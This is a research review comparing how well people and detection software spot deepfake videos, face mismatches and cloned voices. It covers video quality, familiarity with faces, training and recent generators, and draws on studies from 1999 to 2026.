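In early 2025 a US judge asked a team at Northwestern University for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. The judge's video was shaky, and his face was often small and went partly out of view when he swung the axe. Detection software failed to recognise the fakes. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested whether ordinary footage causes this problem more generally. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, they compared 200 people with 95 software detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos.

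DF40 is an existing collection of videos in which most people face the camera in good light. For CharadesDF, the researchers asked 100 people to film themselves at home doing everyday things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. Each participant in the test rated 60 roughly 30-second videos from one of the two sets on a five-point scale from "definitely a deepfake" to "definitely authentic".

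| | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine videos | 500 from YouTube | 500 home recordings |
| Fakes | 500 from ten face-swap and reenactment methods | 500 from five face-swap models in one public program |
| Median share of the frame that the face fills | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Median sharpness score | 74 | 40 |
| Average accuracy of people | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average accuracy of detectors | 61.0% | 53.7% |

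Postiglione and colleagues then measured 20 features of each video and looked for those that predicted people's accuracy. Face size mattered most. On DF40, accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest. With the other 19 features held constant, accuracy was about 4.6 percentage points higher for each increase of one standard deviation in face size (about 7% of the frame). On CharadesDF, the rise was weaker and not statistically reliable.

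Blur and sharpness had no reliable effect on people's accuracy in either DF40 or CharadesDF. In DF40, people were slightly more accurate when the picture was less grainy. All 20 features together explained only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between videos in DF40 and 6% in CharadesDF, so most of the variation came from something else, perhaps the quality of the fake itself.

Size here means the share of the frame the face fills, which determines how large it looks on a participant's screen. The number of pixels between the eyes, a better measure of how much detail the camera recorded, had no reliable effect on people after accounting for the face's share of the frame. The result therefore resembles the effect of distance more than that of downsampling. However, the researchers didn't assign face sizes at random, and close-ups may differ from wider shots in other ways, such as how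 much the person moves.

The lack of an effect of blur counts against the simple version of the argument, but less strongly in DF40 than in CharadesDF. DF40 contained few blurred faces, and its median face had 56 pixels between the eyes, so it was roughly 200 pixels tall. Most of its faces were probably large and sharp enough to show quite fine artefacts. CharadesDF had many blurred or hazy faces, but the analysis left out 221 of its videos because software could not find a face in them. Those may well have been the videos in which the face was hardest to see.

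People also did better overall on CharadesDF, the set with the worse picture quality, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor quality hides fakes. Chance could explain the gap, since it was only about four points and each set had its own group of 100 participants, but a more likely explanation is that the sets contained different fakes. CharadesDF's came from a program that people without technical skills can use, and the researchers chose one of its five models, an older one, partly for its lower quality. The people in its home videos also turned their heads, moved about and put objects in front of their faces, and a face swap may fail visibly then even in a blurry picture.

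So CharadesDF may have been easier because its fakes were worse or had more chances to contain errors, and either could have outweighed a real loss of accuracy from blur. The comparison cannot separate these effects, but it does show that people can do fairly well on ordinary phone footage when they have half a minute and know that fakes are likely.

Neither the participants' opinion of their own skill nor their familiarity with deepfakes predicted who would do well. They tended to be overconfident when they called a video genuine and underconfident when they called one fake, so a viewer who sees nothing wrong with a video should probably trust that impression less than they are inclined to.

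### The same videos at two resolutions

Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, prepared every video in a high-resolution and a low-resolution version, so the fakes were the same at both resolutions. Their 160 videos included 20 from each of seven deepfake categories and 20 genuine ones. Each of 271 participants watched 20 silent five-second clips and rated them on a five-point scale from "definitely taken by camera" to "definitely computer generated".

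The researchers measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine video. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on where a viewer draws the line between "fake" and "genuine".

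People's average AUC was 93.1, and it was more than 8 points higher on the high-resolution videos than on the low-resolution ones. How much 8 points means depends on where they fall. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = 100 × Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A rise from 89 to 97 takes d′ from 1.7 to 2.7, a large improvement. A rise from 54 to 62 takes it only from 0.1 to 0.4. With an average of 93, the gain that Hasan and colleagues found is probably closer to the first example.

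However, these scores measure the accuracy of a panel, not of a person watching alone. The researchers averaged the ratings for each video, about 17 per clip (5,420 ratings over 320 clips), before calculating AUC. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual judgements, and pooled ratings were also far more accurate than individual ones in the experiment by Postiglione and colleagues. A single viewer would have had a lower AUC, and might have gained more or less than 8 points from the better picture.

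Hasan and colleagues also report an average d′ of 7.0 for people, which is much too high to take literally. In six of the seven comparisons, the panel called none of the genuine videos fake, so d′ depends on how the calculation handles a false alarm rate of zero.

Even so, this is better evidence on resolution than the comparison between DF40 and CharadesDF, because the people, movements and forgery methods were the same at both resolutions. It supports the claim that poor picture quality makes fakes harder to spot, but it doesn't show whether the faces stayed recognisable. Participants also had only five seconds to look for whatever detail remained.

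### Whether software can make up the loss

Detection software might still find artefacts that a bad connection hides from people. That looked promising when Prasad, Hadar and colleagues (2022), in *Human vs. Automatic Detection of Deepfake Videos Over Noisy Channels*, had 192 people judge real and fake videos with and without transmission errors. They had in mind wireless security cameras and video calls from moving vehicles. Random noise distracted people badly, but neural networks classified the distorted videos perfectly, even when trained only on clean ones.

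That result comes from an earlier generation of fakes and detectors. The detectors Postiglione and colleagues tested on CharadesDF did little better than guessing. When Hasan and colleagues tested detectors and people, high resolution raised the average AUC by only 1.9 points, and two detectors did worse at high resolution.

Social media platforms compress a video again each time someone reposts it. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, imitated the settings of six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and Instagram, and passed videos through them repeatedly. Within five rounds, the AUC of one detector that looks for traces in fine detail fell from 93 to nearly 50. The frequencies that hold those traces are the ones platform encoders round off most heavily. On a benchmark of 10,000 such videos, none of 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes at a false alarm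 rate of 1%.

People did poorly on these videos too. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of the clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, who judged 44.5% of the fakes and 33.1% of the genuine clips to be fake, a d′ of about 0.3. The specialists did no better than the students. Compression may not be the main reason for the poor results. The fakes came from recent generators, and the researchers had cropped some clips and changed the speed of others to remove clues.

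### When the impersonator chooses the connection

Poor quality on a call may be accidental, but an impersonator can also create it deliberately. They can lower the resolution, sit far from the camera, or freeze the picture and blame hotel wifi. A viewer who already knows the target's face can still recognize it in a poor picture, so the impersonator loses little by degrading it.

On a poor-quality video call, seeing nothing wrong may be very weak evidence that the caller is real. Suppose that on a clear call, viewers notice something odd in 60% of fakes and 10% of genuine calls. Noticing nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 40/90, or 0.44, which cuts the odds of a fake by more than half. If a bad connection means viewers notice something odd in only 15% of fakes, and still in 10% of genuine calls, the ratio is 85/90, or 0.94, and noticing nothing lowers the odds of a fake by only about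 6%.

Some viewers react to poor quality by becoming suspicious. Wegmann and colleagues showed 333 American adults a genuine two-minute talk about viruses, either as filmed or with a faint, drifting copy of the picture laid over it. Those who saw the distorted version rated the message as less credible, on a combined measure of accuracy, authenticity and believability. The participants were rating a message rather than looking for an impersonator, and they may be more forgiving of the blocks and freezes familiar from video calls. But if viewers react the same way on calls, they would be more likely to judge both real and fake callers to be fake, without getting better at telling them apart.

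How suspicious poor video should seem depends on how often honest callers have it too. Suppose that 60% of impersonators appear on poor video. If the real person travels constantly and has poor video on half of their calls, the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, and poor video is almost no evidence of impersonation. If the real person calls from a well-equipped office and has poor video on only 5% of their calls, the ratio is 12. That is a good reason to check further, but it is far from proof. If one call in 1,000 is an impersonation, a ratio of 12 raises the probability to only about 1.2%.

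These ratios can also change once impersonators learn how people react. Impersonators can keep sending bad pictures if a company's staff routinely excuse them. But if staff treat every bad picture as a warning, a competent impersonator has a reason to send a clear one, which gives staff more to examine.

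## Matching unfamiliar faces and recognising familiar ones

A bad connection does little to hinder an impersonator when the viewer already knows the target's face, but many checkers don't know it. A clerk with a customer's passport, or an accountant on a call with a lawyer they have never met, can only compare the face they see with a photograph. Psychologists call this task face matching, and people are often surprised by how badly they do it, even with sharp pictures and no time limit.

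Face-matching experiments mostly use genuine pictures of real people, so they test judgements of identity rather than authenticity. A picture of a different person, the impostor, takes the place of the fake. A hit means correctly saying that two pictures show different people, and a false alarm means saying so when they show the same person.

### Strangers in good light

Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, showed people a stranger's face from high-quality video with an array of ten face photographs, and asked whether the stranger was among the ten. The video and the photographs came from different cameras, but Megreya and Burton (2008) note that the researchers took all the images on the same day. The stranger was in half the arrays, and people made errors on about 30% of arrays whether or not the stranger was present.

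Participants still made many mistakes when every array contained the target. Letting them replay a short video of the target as often as they liked improved the results only slightly. They relied mainly on external features such as the hair and the outline of the face, which an impostor can copy fairly easily.

In 1997, Kemp, Towell and Pike tested whether supermarket cashiers could match shoppers to the photographs on their credit cards. According to Times Higher Education, 44 students shopped with the cards, some of which showed other people. *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) reports that the cashiers caught 36% of the wrong cards when the photograph resembled the shopper, and only 66% when it bore no particular resemblance. The photographs were just 2 cm square, which is likely to have made matching harder. However, *Learning Faces* (Jones,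 Dwyer and Lewis, 2015) points out that the cashiers knew they were taking part in a study. They were probably more careful than usual.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 passport officers at their desks in Sydney. The officers had ten seconds to compare each student who came to the desk with a photograph on a laptop. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of those that showed the student. The job itself is probably harder. The photographs that did show the student were only days old, and the experimenters had to pick each impostor from a varied group of 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them.

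In a second test, officers and students compared new photographs with photographs that were two years old or came from official documents. They correctly judged 89% of the different-person pairs but only 71% of the same-person pairs. People come to look less like their old photographs, and both groups tended to mistake the changed face for a different person. The officers spent much longer on each pair but did better than the students in only one of the four conditions. On a standard matching test with six seconds per pair, officers scored 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

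Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* similarly reports on officers who checked an average of 60 software-generated lists of possible matches a day at work. In the experiment, they made mistakes on about half the lists and did no better than untrained students.

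### Less time and fewer pixels

Two seconds may be enough to take in a pair of clear photographs. In *Exploring the time course of face matching*, Ozbek and Bindemann (2011) showed participants pairs of strangers' faces for 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 milliseconds, or with no time limit. Accuracy peaked within two seconds, after participants had looked at each face about twice. However, mixing the viewing times made participants worse at noticing when the faces belonged to different people, even with unlimited time, which may have hidden some of the benefit of looking longer. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* that participants could also keep thinking after the faces had disappeared.

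Bindemann and colleagues instead imitated a passport queue. A progress bar showed how many faces remained, and a speed gauge turned red if the participant fell behind an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair. People could spend longer on a difficult pair and catch up later. Accuracy fell under time pressure, but the pace at which it began to fall varied between 8 and 2 seconds per pair.

Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, made the task more realistic. Their 80 participants compared good portraits with student ID photographs at least three months older, and only 15 of the 200 pairs showed different people. Sensitivity was lower with time targets of 4 and 2 seconds than with 10 seconds, and at 2 seconds participants detected 58% of the mismatched pairs.

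Performance also changed during the session. Detection of impostors fell from 74% in the first 40 pairs to 53% in the last 40, while correct acceptance of same-person pairs rose from 66% to 81%. The table compares this change with the passport results, using d′ and c calculated from the average percentages. A positive c means a bias towards answering "same person".

| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
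|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live passport check (White and colleagues) | 86% | 6% | 2.64 | 0.24 |
| New photographs against older ones (White and colleagues) | 89% | 29% | 1.80 | −0.35 |
| Student ID, first 40 pairs (Fysh and Bindemann) | 74% | 34% | 1.06 | −0.12 |
| Student ID, last 40 pairs (Fysh and Bindemann) | 53% | 19% | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Over the session, the participants' ability to tell faces apart (d′) barely changed, but their response bias (c) shifted by half a unit towards answering "same". This may be because "same" was nearly always the right answer, but the shift also appeared in the 2016 experiment, where half the pairs were mismatches.

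This drift complicates the claim in *Understanding face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2022) that time pressure selectively impairs people's ability to tell that two faces belong to different people. In the 2016 experiment, it did so for participants whose time pressure rose during the session. For those whose time pressure fell, it reduced accuracy on same-person pairs instead. Time pressure lowers sensitivity, but whether the extra mistakes admit impostors or turn away honest people seems to depend on whether the checker is inclined to answer "same" or "different" at the time.

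Identifying a stranger seen earlier also relies on memory. Across experiments of this kind, people averaged 53% correct after shorter exposures and 66% after longer ones. An extra second helped more when the exposure was short.

Poor resolution also makes strangers harder to match. *Forensic Facial Comparison*, a review of the field, reports that heavy pixelation can cut the performance of trained people by up to half. It puts the minimum for identifying someone from a frontal view at 10 to 16 pixels across the face for a known person and 20 for an unknown one. Identification at these resolutions is possible but far from reliable. Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing CCTV*, found that pixelation reduced matching accuracy but that averaging several pixelated pictures of the same person made up for the loss. Several poor pictures can therefore be more useful than one, provided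 they all show the same person.

### How much familiarity helps

The security camera at the University of Glasgow's psychology department recorded about four seconds of poor video whenever someone came in. Burton and colleagues showed 60 people such clips of ten lecturers, then asked them to pick those ten out of 20 good photographs by rating each from 1 to 7. Twenty viewers were students of all ten lecturers, 20 were students from other departments and 20 were police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service. The lecturers' own students were very accurate. The students from other departments did poorly, and the police did no better.

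Part of that advantage may have come from memory. A student who recognised a lecturer in the video could remember the name, whereas a student who didn't know the lecturer had to remember a blurry face. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 25 psychology students to identify people during three-second clips. The researchers covered the person's head or body with a black rectangle, or replaced the smooth motion with seven still frames to disguise the walk. Hiding the body or the walk reduced recognition a little, but hiding the head reduced it drastically. The students were recognising faces, even though each face occupied very few lines of the picture.

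In *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, Jenkins and Kerr (2013) took portraits with a 39-megapixel camera and enlarged the reflections of bystanders in the sitters' eyes. The bystanders' faces covered an average of 322 pixels, about as many as a 16-by-20 grid. Participants compared each reflection with a good photograph of the same person or of the most similar-looking student in a group of 108. People who didn't know the faces were right 71% of the time, and classmates were right 84% of the time. If neither group favoured "same" or "different" answers, familiarity nearly doubled sensitivity, from a d′ of 1.1 to 2.0.

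In a second test, ten people who had known Jenkins for an average of 18 years saw his reflection among those of five strangers. Nine of them named him, and they wrongly put a name to a stranger in 10% of cases. The experiments were small, with no time limit and only a handful of faces, but they show that friends can recognise someone in a picture too poor for strangers to use with any confidence.

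The advantage of knowing a face doesn't fit neatly under either a resource limit or a data limit. Strangers still make mistakes with clear photographs and unlimited time, so extra effort does not solve the problem. But the evidence is in the picture, because someone who knows the person can use it, while a stranger lacks the outside knowledge needed to do so.

### What a familiar viewer knows

People who don't know a face can only judge how alike two pictures look. Fysh and Bindemann (2022) asked 71 students to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person and then rate how similar the faces were. Accuracy rose with rated similarity for same-person pairs (correlations of 0.73 and 0.88 in two sets) and fell with it for different-person pairs (−0.79). Megreya and Burton (2006), in *Unfamiliar faces are not faces*, found that people who match unfamiliar faces well also tend to match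 upside-down faces well. This suggests that they use a general skill at comparing patterns rather than the skill people use to recognise friends.

Lighting, age, expression, weight and the lens can make two photographs of one person differ more than photographs of two people. One explanation of familiarity is that viewers learn from repeated encounters which of these changes are normal for that person. Someone who has seen a colleague tired, laughing, unshaven and badly lit can recognise him in a new picture that looks unlike how he has looked before, and reject a stranger who resembles him. Another explanation gives more weight to holistic processing, in which the brain takes in the features and their arrangement as a unit.

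Searston and Carragher (2026), in *Identity in the spotlight*, tested how much knowing a face helps when only fragments of it are visible. Viewers saw four round windows, one in each quarter of a face. Three windows showed parts of one photograph, and the fourth showed part of another photograph, either of the same person or of somebody else. No feature appeared twice, so viewers could not compare two images of the same feature. The 97 participants were right on 57.0% of trials with celebrities and 54.1% with unknown models, both slightly better than guessing. When the researchers shuffled the three matching windows, a new group scored 53.1% on celebrities and 55.5% on the models. Turning the display upside down reduced accuracy on celebrities to chance. Knowing a face seems to help little without the normal layout.

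Familiarity can begin to form quickly. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten two-second views of a face made people better at matching it afterwards. The improvement was limited to internal features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, which matter more for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones.

In *Objective Neural Markers of Identity Familiarization via Passive Exposure*, Nguyen, Ficco and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this learning in the brain. They recorded the electrical brain activity of 28 people who watched six faces a second while attending to a cross that sometimes changed colour. Every sixth picture showed the same target person, and the faces in between kept changing. If the brain responds differently to the target, its activity should pulse once a second. After three 84-second sequences of good police-style photographs, this pulse had become stronger than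 in a control sequence where every sixth face was a different person. By then participants had seen the target about 250 times, for a total of roughly 42 seconds.

After four sequences, the signal-to-noise score was 5.75 for the good photographs, 5.47 for the control and 5.52 for the security-camera-style pictures. The low score for the camera pictures suggests that people learn a new face more slowly from poor images. It doesn't prove that they learned nothing, because the control used only good photographs. Each type of picture also had only one target person, whose face may have been easier or harder to learn than the others. The brain response measured here is also not the same as recognition, and its strength did not predict participants' scores on ordinary face tests.

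These results are a reason for caution when an employee has met the chief executive only in small video tiles. The employee may feel that they know the face but have learned little about it.

### When recognition helps the impersonator

Familiarity is a strong defence against a human lookalike. Suppose a clerk recognises the boss in 98% of genuine calls and mistakes a lookalike for her in 5% of attempts. Recognition then has a likelihood ratio of 5/98, or about 0.05, and cuts the odds of an impersonation by about 95%. Now suppose the impersonator uses a deepfake built from the boss's own pictures, which passes for her in 95% of attempts. The ratio is then 95/98, or about 0.97, so recognition is almost no evidence that the caller is genuine. If the clerk still treats it as strong evidence, familiarity makes the clerk easier to deceive.

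Searston and Carragher's results hint at such a problem. Participants leaned towards answering "same" more strongly with celebrities (c = 0.22) than with unknown models (c = 0.08). The average d′ and c imply that they accepted roughly 66% of same-person displays of celebrities and 58% of those of models, but also about half of the different-person displays in both cases. Knowing the faces therefore helped them accept correct matches but did not help them reject false ones. An earlier study with the same celebrities found a similar leaning and offered the possible explanation that people may forget that celebrities have lookalikes.

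The Glasgow experiment with black rectangles supports the same conclusion. Students identified their lecturers almost entirely by the face, and made poor use of build, clothes and walk when the face was hidden. A face swap keeps the performer's body and movements, but Burton and colleagues did not test whether people notice a familiar face on the wrong body. That might be easier than naming someone from the body alone.

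A close colleague may also notice an unusual turn of phrase or a badly timed smile that a stranger would miss. Familiarity might therefore make people both more sensitive to fakes and more inclined to answer "genuine". The face-matching experiments do not show which effect is larger, because their participants never saw a fake of someone they knew. A researcher could test this by showing genuine and fake clips of the same person to colleagues and to strangers, then comparing d′ and c between the two groups. If recognition misleads people, the colleagues should have a higher c without a much higher d′.

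### Super-recognisers and five minutes of training

Some people are far better with faces than others. White and colleagues found that some passport officers scored 100% on a test while others scored below 70%, and they recommend selecting staff by ability. People with exceptional ability are called super-recognisers. Bobak, Hancock and Bate (2015), in *Super‐recognisers in Action*, found that super-recognisers were better than ordinary people at matching faces to line-ups and recognising faces from video.

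Selecting people who are already good at matching faces seems easier than teaching the skill. In *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching*, Megreya (2018) told 20 students to compare faces one feature at a time, much as the Sydney officers had been trained to do, and their accuracy did not change. Another 20, told to look at each face as a whole, became faster but less accurate, especially when the faces belonged to different people. A quick overall impression is therefore a bad way to check a stranger's face, though it may work well for friends.

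People who are good at recognising faces might not be good at telling real faces from generated ones, since a generated face can also be memorable. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, using 80 photographs of real people and 80 faces generated by StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator used in the studies of brief viewing. Participants saw one face at a time for up to ten seconds. Some first had about five minutes of training, in which they saw examples of artefacts (a tooth in the middle of the mouth, an odd hairline), judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the examples again.

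| Group | Hit rate | d′ | c | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 2.2 s |
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.6 s |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 4.3 s |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 3.0 s |

The negative d′ means that untrained ordinary participants called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. Gray and colleagues attribute this to the generator's tendency to produce near-average faces, which look familiar and therefore real. Untrained super-recognisers did not show this pattern, but they did no better than guessing.

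Hit rates were 23 percentage points higher among trained super-recognisers than among untrained ones, and 20 points higher among trained ordinary participants. Some of the increase came from wariness, since the bias towards answering "real" disappeared in both groups. The rest came from skill, as d′ was higher by about 0.7 for super-recognisers and 0.4 for ordinary participants, though the difference between those gains could be due to chance. False-alarm rates, estimated from the averages, stayed near 37% among super-recognisers and rose from about 46% to just over 50% among ordinary participants. Five minutes of training therefore brought ordinary participants up to chance level and made super-recognisers moderately good.

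In one task, participants saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one, so a tendency to answer "real" could not affect their scores. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Trained ordinary participants were right 48% of the time, compared with 42% for untrained ones. The gains were smaller in this task, but they confirm that training did more than make people suspicious.

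Super-recognisers gained at least as much as everyone else from learning about artefacts, so Gray and colleagues infer that their original advantage came from something else. Training also roughly doubled the time people spent on each face, so some of the benefit may have come from looking longer. Among ordinary participants, training improved accuracy by more than 10 points on 47 of the 80 generated faces and reduced it on nine.

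The test directly followed the training and used the same generator, and the trained and untrained groups were different people, so the experiment did not test how long the skill lasts or whether it carries over to a newer generator with different flaws. Super-recognisers' talent does not clearly extend to moving faces either. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier study of deepfake videos in which super-recognisers were no more accurate than anyone else.

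## Recent generated video and cloned voices

A poor connection can hide the flaws in a fake, but some recent generators produce so few flaws that a person may find nothing wrong even with a sharp picture, a clear recording and time to replay it. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that this happens with some generated video and with short clips of cloned speech. Results vary so much between generators that average scores are a poor guide to how often it happens.

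### Five seconds of silent video

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people detect the newest generated video. Its dataset contains 271 genuine clips and 2,420 fakes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Every clip lasts five seconds and shows one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The generators made each fake from either a written description of a genuine clip (text-to-video) or the clip's first frame, a real picture of the speaker (image-to-video). An impersonator would probably prefer image-to-video, which needs only one photograph of the target.

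Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions of the test. The researchers did not record names but estimate from the timing that about 118 people took part. Each session contained 30 muted clips in random order, with five genuine and five fake clips from each of three collections: DF26, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2. The fakes in the last two include face swaps and reenactments. Participants did not know how many clips were fake, and they could replay each one up to ten times. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published percentages.

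| Collection | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance. That would be right if participants had also called about half of the genuine clips fake, but they did so only 24% of the time. Someone who guessed, and said "fake" equally often, would have caught 24% of the fakes. A d′ of about 0.8 is a modest ability, enough for a viewer with no leaning to get 65% of clips right. (The researchers' counts for the separate generators add up to 51.1% rather than 52.6%, but that would lower d′ only to 0.73.)

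The c of 0.32 reflects the DF26 fakes arousing less suspicion than the others, rather than people becoming more trusting when they saw a DF26 clip. People judged all three collections mixed together, and the false alarm rate barely changed, so their threshold for saying "fake" probably stayed the same. Because the same people judged all the clips under the same conditions, the result is good evidence that the newer fakes were harder to spot.

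### A fake with no visible trace

The average combines very different results. The table uses a false alarm rate of 24% for every generator, and its last column gives the AUC of GenD-PE, the detector that did best on average.

| Generator and mode | Fakes called fake | d′ | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0, text | 76.5% | 1.43 | 66.5 |
| Wan 2.6, text | 75.2% | 1.39 | 88.3 |
| Kling 3.0, text | 58.5% | 0.92 | 71.0 |
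| Wan 2.2, text | 52.1% | 0.76 | 58.6 |
| Veo 3.1, text | 47.5% | 0.64 | 76.6 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, image | 46.0% | 0.61 | 64.8 |
| LTX 2.3, text | 45.4% | 0.59 | 71.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, text | 42.7% | 0.52 | 82.7 |
| Wan 2.2, image | 33.6% | 0.28 | 66.1 |
| LTX 2.3, image | 25.2% | 0.04 | 81.5 |

People called the image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3 fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called genuine clips fake. As Shykula and colleagues point out, we should expect this from fakes with no perceptible flaw, since viewers sometimes call genuine clips fake too. The comparison is fair because the fakes started from the first frames of the genuine clips.

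The result rests on only 107 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 34%, and the true d′ could be as high as 0.3. It is also the lowest of ten results, so it is probably partly due to chance. Even so, an ordinary viewer could have learned very little from these clips.

This looks like a data limit, and watching the same clip for longer is unlikely to overcome it. The experiment didn't test that directly. Participants could replay the clips, but the median response time after the first play began was 6.5 seconds for correct answers and 8.7 seconds for incorrect ones, so most people watched a clip once or a little more. The best reason to doubt that replays would help is that some of Kamali and colleagues' photographs still fooled people who had unlimited time. A longer clip might reveal more, because image-to-video output drifts from its starting frame as it runs.

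Three automated detectors still separated the LTX clips from genuine ones fairly well, with AUCs between 79.5 and 83.8. The files therefore contained evidence that people could not see or did not know how to use, so the data limit applies to unaided viewers rather than to every observer.

The result was the opposite for Grok Imagine. People caught three quarters of its fakes, while eight of the nine detectors had AUCs below 50, meaning they tended to rate genuine clips as more likely to be fake than Grok's fakes. All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The researchers retrained GenD-PE on some of HunyuanVideo's image-to-video clips and tested it on other scenes. Its AUC rose from 66.5 to 96.8 on Grok's fakes but fell from 86.5 to 67.0 on LTX's image-to-video clips.

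### Still faces and face swaps

In *DF26*, then, how hard a fake was to detect depended on who or what was judging it. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between still faces and videos. First, 2,203 undergraduates each rated how real 200 faces seemed, viewing each face for at least three seconds. Half the faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator released in 2020. The students called 31% of the fakes and 33% of the genuine faces fake, so they could barely, if at all, tell them apart (d′ of about zero). The better of two detectors classified 97% of the faces correctly.

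Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos, half of them deepfakes from a 2020 collection. They called 50% of the fakes and 25% of the genuine videos fake, for a d′ of 0.67. This time the two detectors classified only 49% and 39% of the videos correctly. The better one labeled 83% of the fakes as fake, but also 86% of the genuine videos.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that machines are better at detecting fake still images and people are better at detecting fake video, perhaps because movement gives people more cues. Movement may well help, but the two experiments differed in other important ways. The researchers had removed StyleGAN2 faces with visible warping, which eliminated many of the flaws a viewer might have noticed. They chose still-image detectors known to work on fakes of that type, but deliberately chose video detectors that had never been trained on the test collection.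 Postiglione and colleagues also found that people beat detectors on face-swap video, and the recordings in that study also differed from the detectors' training material.

Still images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators in an experiment with 524 people. Before any training, participants judging one face at a time were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, 75% to 82% when they were made through GPT-5, and almost 89% when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer generators often gave faces a polished, idealised look that people noticed at once, while StyleGAN2's flaws were small and local.

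StyleGAN2 may also have had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection of photographs that supplied the genuine faces in both studies. Its faces therefore probably resemble the genuine ones in framing and lighting. With the newer generators, participants may partly have been distinguishing between two styles of picture. An impersonator who started from a real photograph of the target would remove much of that difference, as happened with the image-to-video clips.

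People can learn to find some of the flaws they miss. Guo and colleagues showed some participants a one-to-three-minute video about the flaws of a single generator, followed by five practice questions. Accuracy on single images rose from 58% to 68% for StyleGAN2 and from 82% to 94% for GPT-5. Five months later, 342 participants from across the experiment took another test, and their accuracy had not declined significantly. A fake may therefore contain detectable flaws even when untrained people perform poorly. Training might also help people find flaws in the LTX clips, but Shykula and colleagues didn't test this.

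People can detect some fakes even from a very restricted view. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) cropped faces to a grey oval without hair, jewellery or background. Their 54 participants called 64.9% of the generated faces and 35.3% of the real ones fake (d′ = 0.76), typically in less than two seconds. They had already seen each face in two earlier tasks.

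The type of fake seems to matter at least as much as its age. In the CelebDF++ part of Shykula and colleagues' test, people caught 94% of the clips from LivePortrait, which animates a still portrait, but only 44% of those from the face-swap program InSwapper. Each figure comes from about 50 answers. Much of a face-swapped video is genuine footage. The InSwapper clips were older than the fully generated clips from Grok Imagine, but fooled people more often.

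### Cloned voices

In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. The voice was made with ElevenLabs, which offers instant voice cloning from $5 a month. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used the same service to clone the voices of 220 American volunteers from two recordings each.

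The study tested identity and authenticity separately. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were clones. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was 11%. Listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker far more often than they mistook a human soundalike, even though they had a genuine recording for comparison. They did not know the speakers personally, so the test doesn't show how well a clone would fool a friend or relative.

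Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and knew that some were AI-generated. They called 60.8% of the clones and 32.6% of the genuine voices fake. The clips in the two tests averaged about five seconds and ranged from less than one second to 53 seconds.

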